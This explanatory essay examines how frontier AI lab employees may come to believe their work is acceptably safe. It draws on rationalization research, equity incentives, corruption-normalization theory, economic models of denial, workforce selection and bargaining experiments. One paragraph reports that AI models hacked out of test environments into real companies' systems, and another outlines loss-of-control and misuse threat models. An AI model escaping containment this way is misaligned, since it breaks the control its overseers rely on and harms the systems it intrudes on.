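# How staff at frontier AI labs may come to believe their work is acceptably safe

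## What sincere self-justification is, and why AI labs raise the question

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026, two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with a departing colleague, Jacob Coxon, that this technology could cause human extinction. Both still worked at Anthropic, which was reportedly developing more powerful models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

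One possible explanation is sincere self-justification, which is a person's honest belief that their work is acceptable, held partly because they have reasons to want it to be true. Those reasons might include a salary, friends at the office, years already spent on the work, or the wish to be a decent person. The same question comes up outside AI, wherever a firm exposes the public to a danger that the public did not choose. The label does not imply that the belief is false, since people at the labs may badly want their work to be justified and also be right that it is.

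Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, with extinction as the worst case. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* groups most of the concerns into loss of control, in which AI agents able to copy and improve themselves pursue their own goals, and misuse, in which a person gets an AI system to help with something like creating a new virus. It also covers disasters short of extinction, such as cyberattacks that bring down power grids or financial systems. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate is not far out of line with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced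 AI. But Nolan mentions no time limit on those answers, so they may be less alarming than his.

### Lying, indifference and being right

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give an everyday case. Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller mistakenly gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and would like to keep it. She soon thinks of reasons why she may: a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, a couple of last week's papers were wet, and everybody keeps wrong change anyway. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched a stranger do the same.

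Dana's reasons are rationalizations. A rationalization is a reason that makes conduct seem acceptable but did not produce the conduct. Dana acted out of a wish for the $20. *A theory of rationalization* (2015), an earlier blog post from the same collaboration, makes it part of the definition that the causes of the belief are very different from the grounds the person offers for it. Dana arrived at these reasons through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

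Dana is neither lying nor indifferent. Schwitzgebel and Ellis require a minimum of sincerity, so the person must accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that her reasons support her belief. A lab employee who told the public that the work was acceptable while privately thinking it indefensible would not meet this definition. An indifferent customer would keep the bill without thinking about it, but Dana goes to some trouble to build a defense, which she would hardly do if she did not care whether she was behaving well.

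It is much harder to tell sincere self-justification from a correct belief that is also convenient. Suppose the seller really had overcharged Dana by $19 the week before. Keeping the money would suit her just as well, but she would now have a reasonable argument for it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests. The first is whether she would stay as confident and look for other reasons if she lost the ones she had. The second is whether she would still find her reasons good enough if she didn't want to keep the money. A researcher at a lab could try the second test by asking whether she would accept her own argument for working there if the lab had never offered her a job.

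Neither test is decisive, because a habitual rationalizer will sometimes land on a good argument, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer them only as diagnostic aids. Self-justification can also be a matter of degree. Someone may lean slightly towards a conclusion on the merits, and a preference may then raise their confidence to moderate. The definition of sincere self-justification includes the word "partly" to cover such cases.

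Self-deception is a narrower idea. *Self-Deception* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal description: a person acquires and keeps a false belief, from some motive and despite contrary evidence, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. The philosopher Alfred Mele's conditions for self-deception, also given in the entry, include that the belief is false and that the person's own evidence favors the opposite. Calling lab staff self-deceived therefore assumes that they are wrong.

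Some philosophers doubt that belief is quite the right word for what happens in such cases. The encyclopedia lists accounts on which the self-deceiver hopes, suspects or imagines, and the article *Rationalization as performative pretense* takes a related view of rationalization, as its title indicates. If this is how it works at the labs, there is reason to look at conduct as well as words, because an engineer could recite a justification fluently, with no intent to mislead, and still not rely on it for an important decision.

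The diagnosis is also easy to abuse. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that quickly assuming other people are rationalizing can itself be a rationalization for dismissing their views. A critic who wants the labs to be in the wrong also has a motive to rationalize.

### "It is safe" and "better us than them"

Staff can justify dangerous work to themselves in two ways. Hazard denial is the belief that the danger is small, unproven or under control. Comparative justification is the belief that the danger is real but that taking part is better than leaving the work to others.

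Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, drew a similar distinction between the two companies. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes and believe that no one else will act responsibly. This is one man's impression of two large workforces, and failing to internalize a danger is milder than denying it. One person can also hold both beliefs. An engineer may think that superhuman AI would be terribly dangerous, that her company is the best one to build it, and that this year's model is fine.

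Hazard denial is the easier belief to test because it concerns the technology itself, which sometimes misbehaves where people can see it. In the summer of 2026, models from more than one developer hacked out of test environments and into the systems of real companies. These incidents were evidence against the belief that the labs had such models under control.

Comparative justification can survive the same incidents. They may even strengthen it, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the more it seems to matter who builds it. The belief depends on a comparison with a world that nobody will observe, in which the company never entered the field. The comparison favors the company only if someone else would have built much the same technology at about the same time with less care, and if the company's entry did not speed everyone up enough to cancel the benefit.

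For a firm, the first part of that usually takes the form of a race narrative, the claim that a less careful rival will build the technology first if the firm slows down. For an individual, it becomes the replacement excuse, the argument that refusing to do the work changes nothing because someone else would do it. One argument can be true when the other is false. A company might be impossible to replace while any one of its engineers is easy to replace, or the reverse might be true for a very unusual engineer.

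In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson describes Anthropic's reasoning as circular and unfalsifiable, and suggests that under such logic nothing could make the company stop. We think this goes too far. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but we can find out how close its rivals are and whether it behaves more carefully than they do. Olson does some of that checking herself when she writes that Anthropic does not appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it refused a British agency access to its latest model for testing. Critics who say that Anthropic's entry made the world more dangerous also rely on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which they can't observe either.

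### How shares, vesting and a listing work

Many lab employees receive part of their pay as equity, meaning company shares or options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set in advance, so it gains value if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions. Employees come to own their equity over time, on a vesting schedule. At Anthropic, most restricted stock units vest over four years of service and also have a condition tied to the company's stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

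IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding options on Anthropic stock had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested. Holders could buy shares at an average price of $2.89, and the offering price when Anthropic listed in November was $83.

According to the same article, the workforce grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. So at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. If their first grants vested evenly over four years, more than half of each grant would still have been unvested.

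Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff mostly have to wait for an occasional tender offer, in which a buyer offers a set price for some of their shares. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. An initial public offering puts the shares on an exchange where anyone can buy them, but employees usually cannot sell all of theirs on the first day. The official US investor guide *Initial public offerings lockup agreements* explains that a lock-up bars insiders, including ordinary employees, from selling for a set period, most often 180 days.

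Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first trading day and can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must use preset trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or at least 60 days for many of them. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists release dates for various groups of holders, some of them after the company publishes its results for the second quarter of 2027.

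Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay, because they normally lose it if they resign. Vested shares give them a reason to want the company to do well, which can persist after they leave.

### Four channels

A lab's workforce might come to hold convenient beliefs about its work by four main routes. Mission framing presents a firm's ordinary commercial work as service to a public good. For example, on the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Equity gives employees a personal stake in the company's success, and so a reason to think well of what it does. Race narratives let people admit the danger and carry on. Selection changes a workforce's average beliefs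 through hiring, self-sorting and departures, without anyone changing their mind. If selection is the main route, most of a lab's staff could hold convenient beliefs even though few of them had talked themselves into those beliefs.

### Evidence that bears on sincerity

Asking people whether they are sincere is not very informative. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that these biases generally operate outside awareness, so a person can feel even-handed while reasoning towards the answer she wants. It is more useful to look at situations where people lose something by holding the belief they profess, or where their usual audience is absent.

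Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a business owner who maintains that things are picking up despite signs that her business will fail, and who takes out a loan on that belief. The loan is decent evidence that she means what she says, but it is no evidence that she is right or that her hopes didn't influence her belief.

It is often unclear what belief, if any, a lab employee's financial decision reflects. Someone who holds on to shares may be under a lock-up, or waiting for a sale date she chose two months ago. Someone who sold in the April tender offer, for less than a third of the November offering price, may have lost faith in the company or wanted to buy a house. A share is also a bet on profits, and a company can be both profitable and dangerous. Financial decisions are even weaker evidence of beliefs about extinction, because shares and cash are equally worthless if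 everyone dies. A person who expects extinction with 10 percent probability therefore has hardly more reason to sell than a person who never thinks about it.

Giving money away looks like a better signal, but it is still ambiguous. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their personal equity in the company, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts the wealth of each at more than $20 billion. We would expect such a pledge from people who mean what they say about public benefit. But if most of that wealth is Anthropic stock, each founder's remaining fifth would be worth around $4 billion, and people who make pledges gain goodwill long before they donate. Generosity with the proceeds is also weak evidence about whether the work was acceptable.

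Private talk can show whether people believe what they tell the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* reports Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, they are less calm than their reassuring public statements suggest. But outsiders mostly learn of private talk from people who choose what to repeat and what to leave out. People speaking privately also have listeners to consider. Olson writes that Anthropic has deep roots in insular AI-safety communities, where people have long treated superintelligence as one of the greatest risks to humanity. A grave remark about extinction in that company may be sincere, or it may just be how colleagues talk to each other.

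Former employees' accounts are valuable because they no longer have a manager to please or a grant to wait for, but those who speak up are an unrepresentative sample. People who left content may have nothing to announce, and people who disagreed with the critics may have stayed for that reason. A former employee may also still own vested shares or have quarreled with the company over something else. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's conduct, which suggests that people tend to accept conclusions that make their earlier choices look reasonable. An engineer who gave up a fortune on principle therefore has a reason to remember the company as reckless, and colleagues who stayed have a similar reason to find it careful.

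## Theories of how a workforce comes to accept a hazard

Dana had to persuade only herself, but a company that does something questionable for years needs hundreds or thousands of people to go along with it, including many who joined long after anyone decided on it. Researchers have mostly studied this in cases of fraud, where the participants were often ordinary people. *Business as usual* (2005), an article by Vikas Anand, Blake Ashforth and Mahendra Joshi about scandals such as Enron and WorldCom, notes that many employees who knowingly took part were caring parents who gave to charity.

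### How corruption becomes normal

Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, explain how corruption becomes normal in an organization through three processes. In institutionalization, a first corrupt act becomes routine. In rationalization, people find self-serving reasons to see the routine as acceptable or even admirable. In socialization, newcomers learn to accept it.

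*Business As Usual*, a summary of the model from Anand's own university, the University of Arkansas, describes a case at a large US pharmacy company. Someone there had noticed that Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, wrongly refused 10 percent of claims and did not correct its errors. An official decided to make up the loss by submitting every tenth claim twice. The duplication became a step in the claims procedure and continued after the official moved to another company. The data-entry operator did not know why she had to duplicate every tenth entry and did it as a routine part of the job.

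Institutionalization begins with an initial decision, which is embedded in procedures and then becomes a routine that people follow without much thought. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, a technical note on the model, places the start of the sequence with the organization's leaders. Dividing the work among many people helps this process along, because each of them sees only a harmless-looking part.

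The table applies Ashforth and Anand's eight types of rationalization to the pharmacy. The official did argue that Medicare owed the money and that shareholders should not suffer for its errors, but the other examples are invented.

| Type | The thought behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | No law clearly forbids this | "The rules don't mention resubmitting a claim." |
| Denial of responsibility | I have no real choice | "My supervisor set up the procedure." |
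| Denial of injury | Nobody is really harmed | "Medicare won't notice a sum this small." |
| Denial of the victim | The injured party deserves it | "They owe us this money." |
| Social weighting | Our critics are no better, or others do worse | "Some pharmacies bill for drugs they never sold." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owe this to my group or cause | "Our shareholders shouldn't pay for Medicare's mistakes." |
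| Metaphor of the ledger | Our good deeds have earned us some credit | "We keep rural branches open at a loss." |
| Refocusing attention | Better to think about something else | "Look how many patients we helped this month." |

Some of these claims may be true; Medicare apparently did owe the pharmacy money. Anand comments that such reasons are meant for use inside the group, so only its members have to accept them, and that they often sound patently self-serving to outsiders.

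Ashforth and Anand describe three ways newcomers are brought into corrupt practices. In co-optation, rewards change how the newcomer sees the practice. A manager whose bonus depends on recovered claims will tend to decide that submitting duplicates is acceptable. In incrementalism, the newcomer starts with something small, such as resubmitting one claim that Medicare really did lose. Her justification for that step makes the next, slightly worse one easier. In compromise, people drift into corruption while trying, often in good faith, to solve a real problem. A manager told both to bill honestly and to save a failing branch might duplicate some claims for just one quarter.

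Social pressure accompanies all three. According to the University of Arkansas, veterans befriend newcomers, set an example, and encourage them to attribute their misgivings to naivety. Anyone who still resists can expect derogatory comments or ostracism meant to make them quit. Anand and Ashforth argue that lasting, collective corruption requires all three processes. Without routines, corruption would be limited to occasional acts by individuals; without rationalizations, a group would be hard to persuade; and without socialization, the practice would die out as the people who started it left.

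The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement overlaps with much of this, but it adds an explanation of why people need rationalizations. In Bandura's account, people usually keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. When they disengage, they stop condemning themselves for one kind of conduct but still apply their standards elsewhere, so the same person can cheat an insurer at work and be honest with the neighbors.

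Bandura also gives more weight to moral justification, which may make people feel obliged to do the work rather than merely permitted to, as an excuse would. In a passage that MyEducator's *Ethics and Social Psychology* quotes, he describes people who portray harmful conduct as "serving socially worthy or moral purposes" and can then act on "a moral imperative". Another of his mechanisms is advantageous comparison, which PA Times' *Ethical Decision-Making* illustrates with the thought "This is not as bad as X". X can be a worse course of action as well as a worse person, so the mechanism covers comparisons that social weighting leaves out.

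### Choosing a belief about a dangerous job

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens treat a worker's belief about danger as something she chooses. This lets them model how far people will distort a belief when being wrong would leave them worse off, which Ashforth and Anand do not address. The worker in the model takes a dangerous job when no protection is available. Fear is unpleasant, so she feels better if she believes the danger is low. Safety equipment later comes on the market, and if she has convinced herself that the job is safe, she won't buy it. She knows the true odds at the start and adopts whichever belief will leave her best off overall.

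In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker's fear matters only in the first year, and safety equipment becomes available in the second. In the second year she faces a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost her the equivalent of $200,000, so her average loss without equipment is $4,000. Equipment that removes the risk is therefore worth buying at $3,000. But if she believes the true figure of 2 percent during the first year, she worries enough that she would pay $1,500 to avoid it. If she believes the risk is 1 percent, she worries half as much. Her beliefs don't affect her chance of an accident in the first year, so the comparison leaves it out.

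| Her belief about the risk | Worry | Equipment | Average accident loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (true) | $1,500 | $3,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| 1.5 percent | $1,125 | $3,000 | $0 | $4,125 |
| 0 percent | $0 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The middle row shows the lowest belief at which she would still buy the equipment, since 1.5 percent of $200,000 is exactly its price. Complete denial leaves her $125 better off than that belief, even though it leads her to skip equipment that is worth the money. If the equipment cost only $2,000, she would do better to believe 1 percent and buy it, for a total of $2,750. She would still underestimate the danger by half, but not by enough to make the serious mistake of skipping the equipment.

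In symbols, let p be the true chance of an accident, L the loss from it, c the price of the equipment, and F the cost of worrying at the true level. Provided that the equipment is worth buying, she chooses denial when

pL − c < F × c/(pL).

The left side is her average loss from going without the equipment, and the right side is the worry she must live with to stay alert enough to buy it.

A false belief therefore does little harm to someone who has no good way of acting on the true one. Most engineers at a large AI lab are in roughly that position on extinction risk. If one of them wrongly decides that the risk is negligible, her own chance of dying in a catastrophe hardly changes, because she had little power over it. Her mistake might matter more to the public, but a purely self-interested worker would not count that, whereas the worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model suffers all the harm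 from her own accident.

However, workers in dangerous jobs do not seem to deny the danger entirely. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), by the economists Kip Viscusi and Charles O'Connor, cites Viscusi's earlier finding that workers perceived more risk in industries that were riskier, and that those who perceived a risk received extra pay for it. This is hard to reconcile with everyone choosing to believe the risk is zero. Workers could still underestimate the risk to a lesser degree, because the correlation would be just as strong if every worker put the risk at exactly half its true level.

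### When denial spreads

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, the worker decides what to believe on her own. Bénabou (2013) argues in *Groupthink* that one person's denial makes denial more attractive to her colleagues when her denial hurts them.

In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project. They all see the same good or bad news about it, and each then decides whether to carry on. If they all carry on, each receives a payoff of θH after good news or θL after bad news. If they all stop, each gets zero. A share α of a member's payoff depends on her own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on her colleagues' efforts. While they wait for the outcome, people also take pleasure in good prospects and dread bad ones, and s is how much this matters to them. One person's denial encourages denial in others if θL is below zero, meaning that carrying on after bad news leaves the group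 worse off than stopping.

Suppose that θH is 10, θL is −20, and good news was 90 percent likely at the outset. A fifth of each member's payoff depends on her own effort, which lowers her payoff by 1, and s is 0.3. If the news is bad, a member who ignores it and carries on loses 1 through her effort and another 4 through the damage it does her, which is a fifth of the 20. Denial therefore lowers her payoff by 5, whatever the others do.

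The benefit of denial does depend on the others. If her colleagues face the news, they stop, and she can look forward to a payoff of zero if she faces it too. Denial would let her look forward to 10 instead, but that hope is worth only 3 to her (0.3 times 10), which is less than 5, so she faces the news.

If her colleagues are in denial, they will carry on and do her 16 of damage. If she faces the news now, she dreads that −16. If she joins in the denial, she can look forward to 7. The figure is 7 rather than 10 because she knows she tends to ignore bad news, so she can't entirely trust her own optimism and falls back on the original odds of 90 percent. The difference between 7 and −16 is 23, which makes denial worth 6.9 to her in hope gained and dread avoided. This is more than the 5 she loses through denial, so she joins in.

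The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Writing q for the initial chance of good news, Bénabou shows that both outcomes are possible, for some intermediate range of s, when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The right side is the damage that colleagues in denial do to each member. It must be larger than the left side, which reflects how appealing good news would be even if colleagues always behaved the same way. In the example, the right side is 16 and the left side is 3.

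If θL is above zero, the effect reverses. An unrealistically hopeful player on a sports team may train harder, which makes her teammates' real prospects less grim and gives them less reason to deny how things stand.

People are more prone to collective denial when much of their welfare depends on the group and they can't easily leave it. Bénabou mentions specialized skills, professional reputations and company pension plans, and unvested shares seem to qualify as well. Enron's employees held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold it, although they could have at nearly any point.

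He also finds that denial and realism tend to spread down a hierarchy. A worker can lose her job because of a manager's reckless investment, while an overzealous worker does the manager little harm. The worker's response to bad news therefore depends heavily on the manager's, with much less influence in the other direction. Worse news can shock a group out of denial by making each person's own mistakes more harmful to them. But if the members' fates are closely tied, or their initial hopes were high, it can push a realistic group into denial, because the damage that colleagues might do becomes too frightening to think about.

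Two features of the model limit what it can explain at an AI lab. First, denial spreads in this way only if the harm falls on the colleagues themselves, as extinction or a collapse in the company's value would. It would not spread if a product injured only strangers while the staff grew rich. Second, Bénabou measures the harm against what would happen if the group stopped. An engineer who is convinced that a rival would build the same system anyway does not think her colleagues make things much worse by carrying on, so their denial gives her little extra reason to ignore the danger. She may still prefer not to think about it, but belief in a race should make denial less contagious.

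### A workforce can change when nobody does

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out his attraction-selection-attrition theory in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. The workforce becomes more alike as a result. Unlike the earlier theories, this one does not require anyone to come to see things differently.

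The evidence for this is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* describes a test in which people with job offers from two organizations chose between them. The two groups differed in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs measured. But Schneider's theory is largely about personality, and people may sort themselves more strongly by their beliefs about the work. Bénabou cites a 2005 model by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it.

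A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. An AI lab is willing to hire any of 1,000 qualified candidates, of whom 500 put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent, 300 at 10 percent, and 200 at 30 percent. Of the least worried candidates, 90 percent accept a job, compared with 60 percent of the middle group and 20 percent of the most worried. Over the next two years, a tenth of the least worried recruits leave, along with a third of the middle group and half of the most worried.

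| Risk estimate | Candidates | Join | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| 10 percent | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 30 percent | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 | 545 |
| Average estimate | 10.0 percent | 5.8 percent | 4.8 percent |

The average estimate among the staff is less than half the average among the candidates, and the most worried people make up fewer than 4 percent of the staff, compared with a fifth of the candidates. No one has changed their estimate, but someone who surveyed the candidates and then the staff might conclude that working at the lab makes people complacent.

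The example does not show that the staff are wrong. If the true risk is 10 percent, as the candidates estimated on average, the staff underestimate it by half, but if it is 3 percent, the staff are much closer than the candidates were.

Selection can also make a workforce more worried. Suppose that another lab advertises its concern about catastrophe and hires 100 of the people who say 2 percent, 150 who say 10 percent and 100 who say 30 percent. Its staff would have an average estimate of 13.4 percent, well above the average for all candidates. But people who believe that the lab is making the danger worse would be unlikely to apply, so that view would probably be underrepresented among its staff. This kind of recruitment favors people who rely on comparative justification rather than hazard denial.

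### A forum post about AI companies

In November 2025, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, applied several of these ideas to AI companies. It starts by observing that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose a company must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world, with no effect otherwise, and the certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. If it cared only about money, it would take the gamble. The post argues that the company might take it even if every employee would prefer the safer option.

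A workforce could come to accept a hazard through selective hiring. In one example, the true risk is 10 percent, but people's estimates of it vary at random. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough for the gamble to seem acceptable, its staff will sincerely but mistakenly support it.

Another mechanism is the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, which can persuade even people who recognize the hazard. The excuse has some basis in fact, because if the company dismisses anyone who objects and hires someone who complies, objecting achieves nothing unless employees and potential recruits act together. The author still advises people not to comply with things they oppose, because replacing them causes delay and probably brings in someone less skilled.

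A company could also split knowledge of a danger between teams. If recognizing the danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk know one each, nobody will recognize it. None of this requires bad intent, and the author expects most of it to come about through ordinary business practice. The author calls the list an existence proof, and admits not knowing which mechanisms operate at AI companies or even whether their overall effect is to make the companies less responsible.

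A commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee replied, agreeing with only part of this. The commenter calls selective hiring "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Colleagues also argue, the commenter says, that someone else would do the work if they didn't. But the commenter thinks that compartmentalized information explains little, and that OpenAI does not really fire people for caring about extinction, with at most one possible exception whose circumstances were complicated. The commenter puts more emphasis on resources, saying that safety work gets much more support if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

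The commenter also guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not regard extinction as a serious prospect, and that probably a majority do not take human-level AI seriously either. Others who express amazement are told that for most people a job is just a job, and that the average Amazon employee doesn't have strong opinions on the future of delivery drones. If this is right, much of what looks like self-justification from outside is lack of interest. This is one person's guess about a company that, by the same account, had roughly doubled in size every year. Another participant objects that indifference was not OpenAI's natural state and could be what remains after people with strong views on safety have stayed away or left.

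Another objection is to the post's main premise, that employees would prefer the safer option if they could get it. One commenter points out that many employees think keeping their company in business lowers the risk, because it can use its influence and money for good and a less responsible company would otherwise take its place. The commenter is unsure how mistaken this is, but is troubled that people at so many different companies believe it of their own. The worry is fair, because if the staff of two labs each believe their own lab is the more careful of the two, at least one group is wrong. Both groups could still be right that some third company would be worse than either.

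In a later reply, the author warns against protecting the theory from evidence. When a study fails to find a particular mechanism, the theory's defenders can always say that the real one is more indirect.

### When the company announces the hazard

Most of these theories come from research on corruption or on dangers that people keep quiet about. The research organization Ethical Systems reports that Ashforth and Anand define corruption as the misuse of authority to benefit oneself, one's unit or the whole organization, and adds that corrupt practices are usually hidden. AI labs are developing a technology openly and legally, and some of their leaders say publicly that it might be catastrophic. One can therefore reasonably doubt whether theories about corruption explain much about these labs.

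Part of Ashforth and Anand's model does not carry over to AI labs. The data-entry operator went along with the fraud because she did not know about it, whereas an engineer at a lab almost certainly knows that some people think her work could end in disaster. The word "misuse" is also a problem because it implies that the conduct is wrong. That seems fair for the pharmacy, but whether building powerful AI is acceptable is disputed. An engineer who says she works at a lab for the good of humanity is appealing to a higher loyalty, but this is not a rationalization if it is really why she took the job and would have been enough without the salary.

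The account of how newcomers adapt seems to apply to practices the whole staff knows about. In *Trusted to Deceive*, Jenkins and Delbridge (2017) studied a British company, which they call VoiceTel, whose receptionists answered the phone for other businesses and pretended to be on their premises. This was legal, and the company had built its business on it from the start. Jenkins and Delbridge interviewed 48 receptionists, 30 of whom talked about lying as part of the job. They conclude that the receptionists overcame their early discomfort through institutionalization, rationalization and socialization, and that many came to take pride in lying well. The staff justified the deception as good customer service that did no harm. Callers still did not know about it, so the case shows only that a company need not hide a practice from its own employees for them to accept it. The stakes were also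 tiny compared with those AI labs talk about.

In *Normalization* (2025), Ashforth extends the argument far beyond corruption, asking how organizations get raw recruits to dispose of bombs, slaughter animals or work in polar research stations. He argues that socialization works in largely the same way whether the goals are good or bad. This makes the theory easier to apply to AI labs, but less useful for criticizing them. A bomb-disposal recruit, for example, learns to be calm about work that is extremely dangerous and well worth doing. If newcomers at a lab became calmer in the same way, that would suggest that their calm came partly from the job, but not that it was misplaced.

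Neither economic model involves secrecy. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, the worker knows the true odds before she adopts a more comfortable belief, and in Bénabou's, everyone in the group sees the bad news. Selection does not require secrecy either, and may work better without it, since candidates must know about a danger to avoid a company because of it.

Bénabou's result that attitudes spread from leaders to subordinates fits the labs less easily. Leaders who warn of extinction should have staff who take extinction seriously, but the OpenAI commenter describes almost the opposite. Perhaps employees learn more from what leaders do than from what leaders say in public. In Bénabou's model, a realist who receives bad news stops working on the project, so a chief executive who announces the danger and then orders a bigger data center is not behaving like a realist. She may have a good reason,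 such as a reckless competitor a few months behind. She could then give her staff that reason, and they could carry on too, without anyone having to deny the danger.

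## Experiments on pay, mission and the replacement excuse

Because of selection, comparing an AI lab's staff with people outside it can't show whether the job changed anyone's mind. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a side, a pay scheme or a cause, so that the groups initially differ only by chance. If their beliefs afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

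### Reading the evidence with a side to take

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people a lawsuit to settle. The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). In the lawsuit, a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would think fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with a real dollar at stake for every $10,000 in the case. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

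Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and the others only after making their guesses. Everyone had the same stake in the bargaining, but only the early group could read the evidence while hoping for a particular answer. Pairs in the early group were less likely to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), by three of the same researchers, reports that across this series of experiments the plaintiffs' guesses at the award were on average almost twice the defendants'.

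The size of the effect remains in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their side first, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. Their Bayesian analysis compared the original finding with the possibility of no effect and mostly favored no effect. They call the replication a success, which seems generous, because it supports the direction of the original result but gives little reason to trust its size.

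*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy on 98 business students whose course grades depended on how well they bargained. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making their guesses. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was $4,676 in pairs that listed weaknesses and $21,783 in pairs that did not.

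The instructions for the list also mentioned that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, so some students may have been responding to that remark rather than to making the list. The remark alone probably would not have been enough, though, because in earlier work the same researchers had told disputants about the bias, and it made no difference to their guesses or to how often they settled. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. If this carries over to AI labs, a talk on cognitive bias would do little for the staff, but having them write out the case against their own work might help a good deal.

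### Paying people to be right

Participants in the lawsuit experiment could earn only a dollar for an accurate guess, so they may not have tried very hard. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examines whether people can drop a partisan view when they have a reason to.

The first experiment recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation,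 the usual measure of how much individuals vary. The first group also put more favorable values on the disputed items, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The effect is small, but the pressure on the auditors was very weak, since nobody had really hired them. They also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

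For the next experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, to act out the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent. The agents first reported openly on what the company was worth. Then, instructed to be as impartial as possible, they gave the experimenter a valuation that their clients never saw. An agent earned an extra $3 if this second figure came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance.

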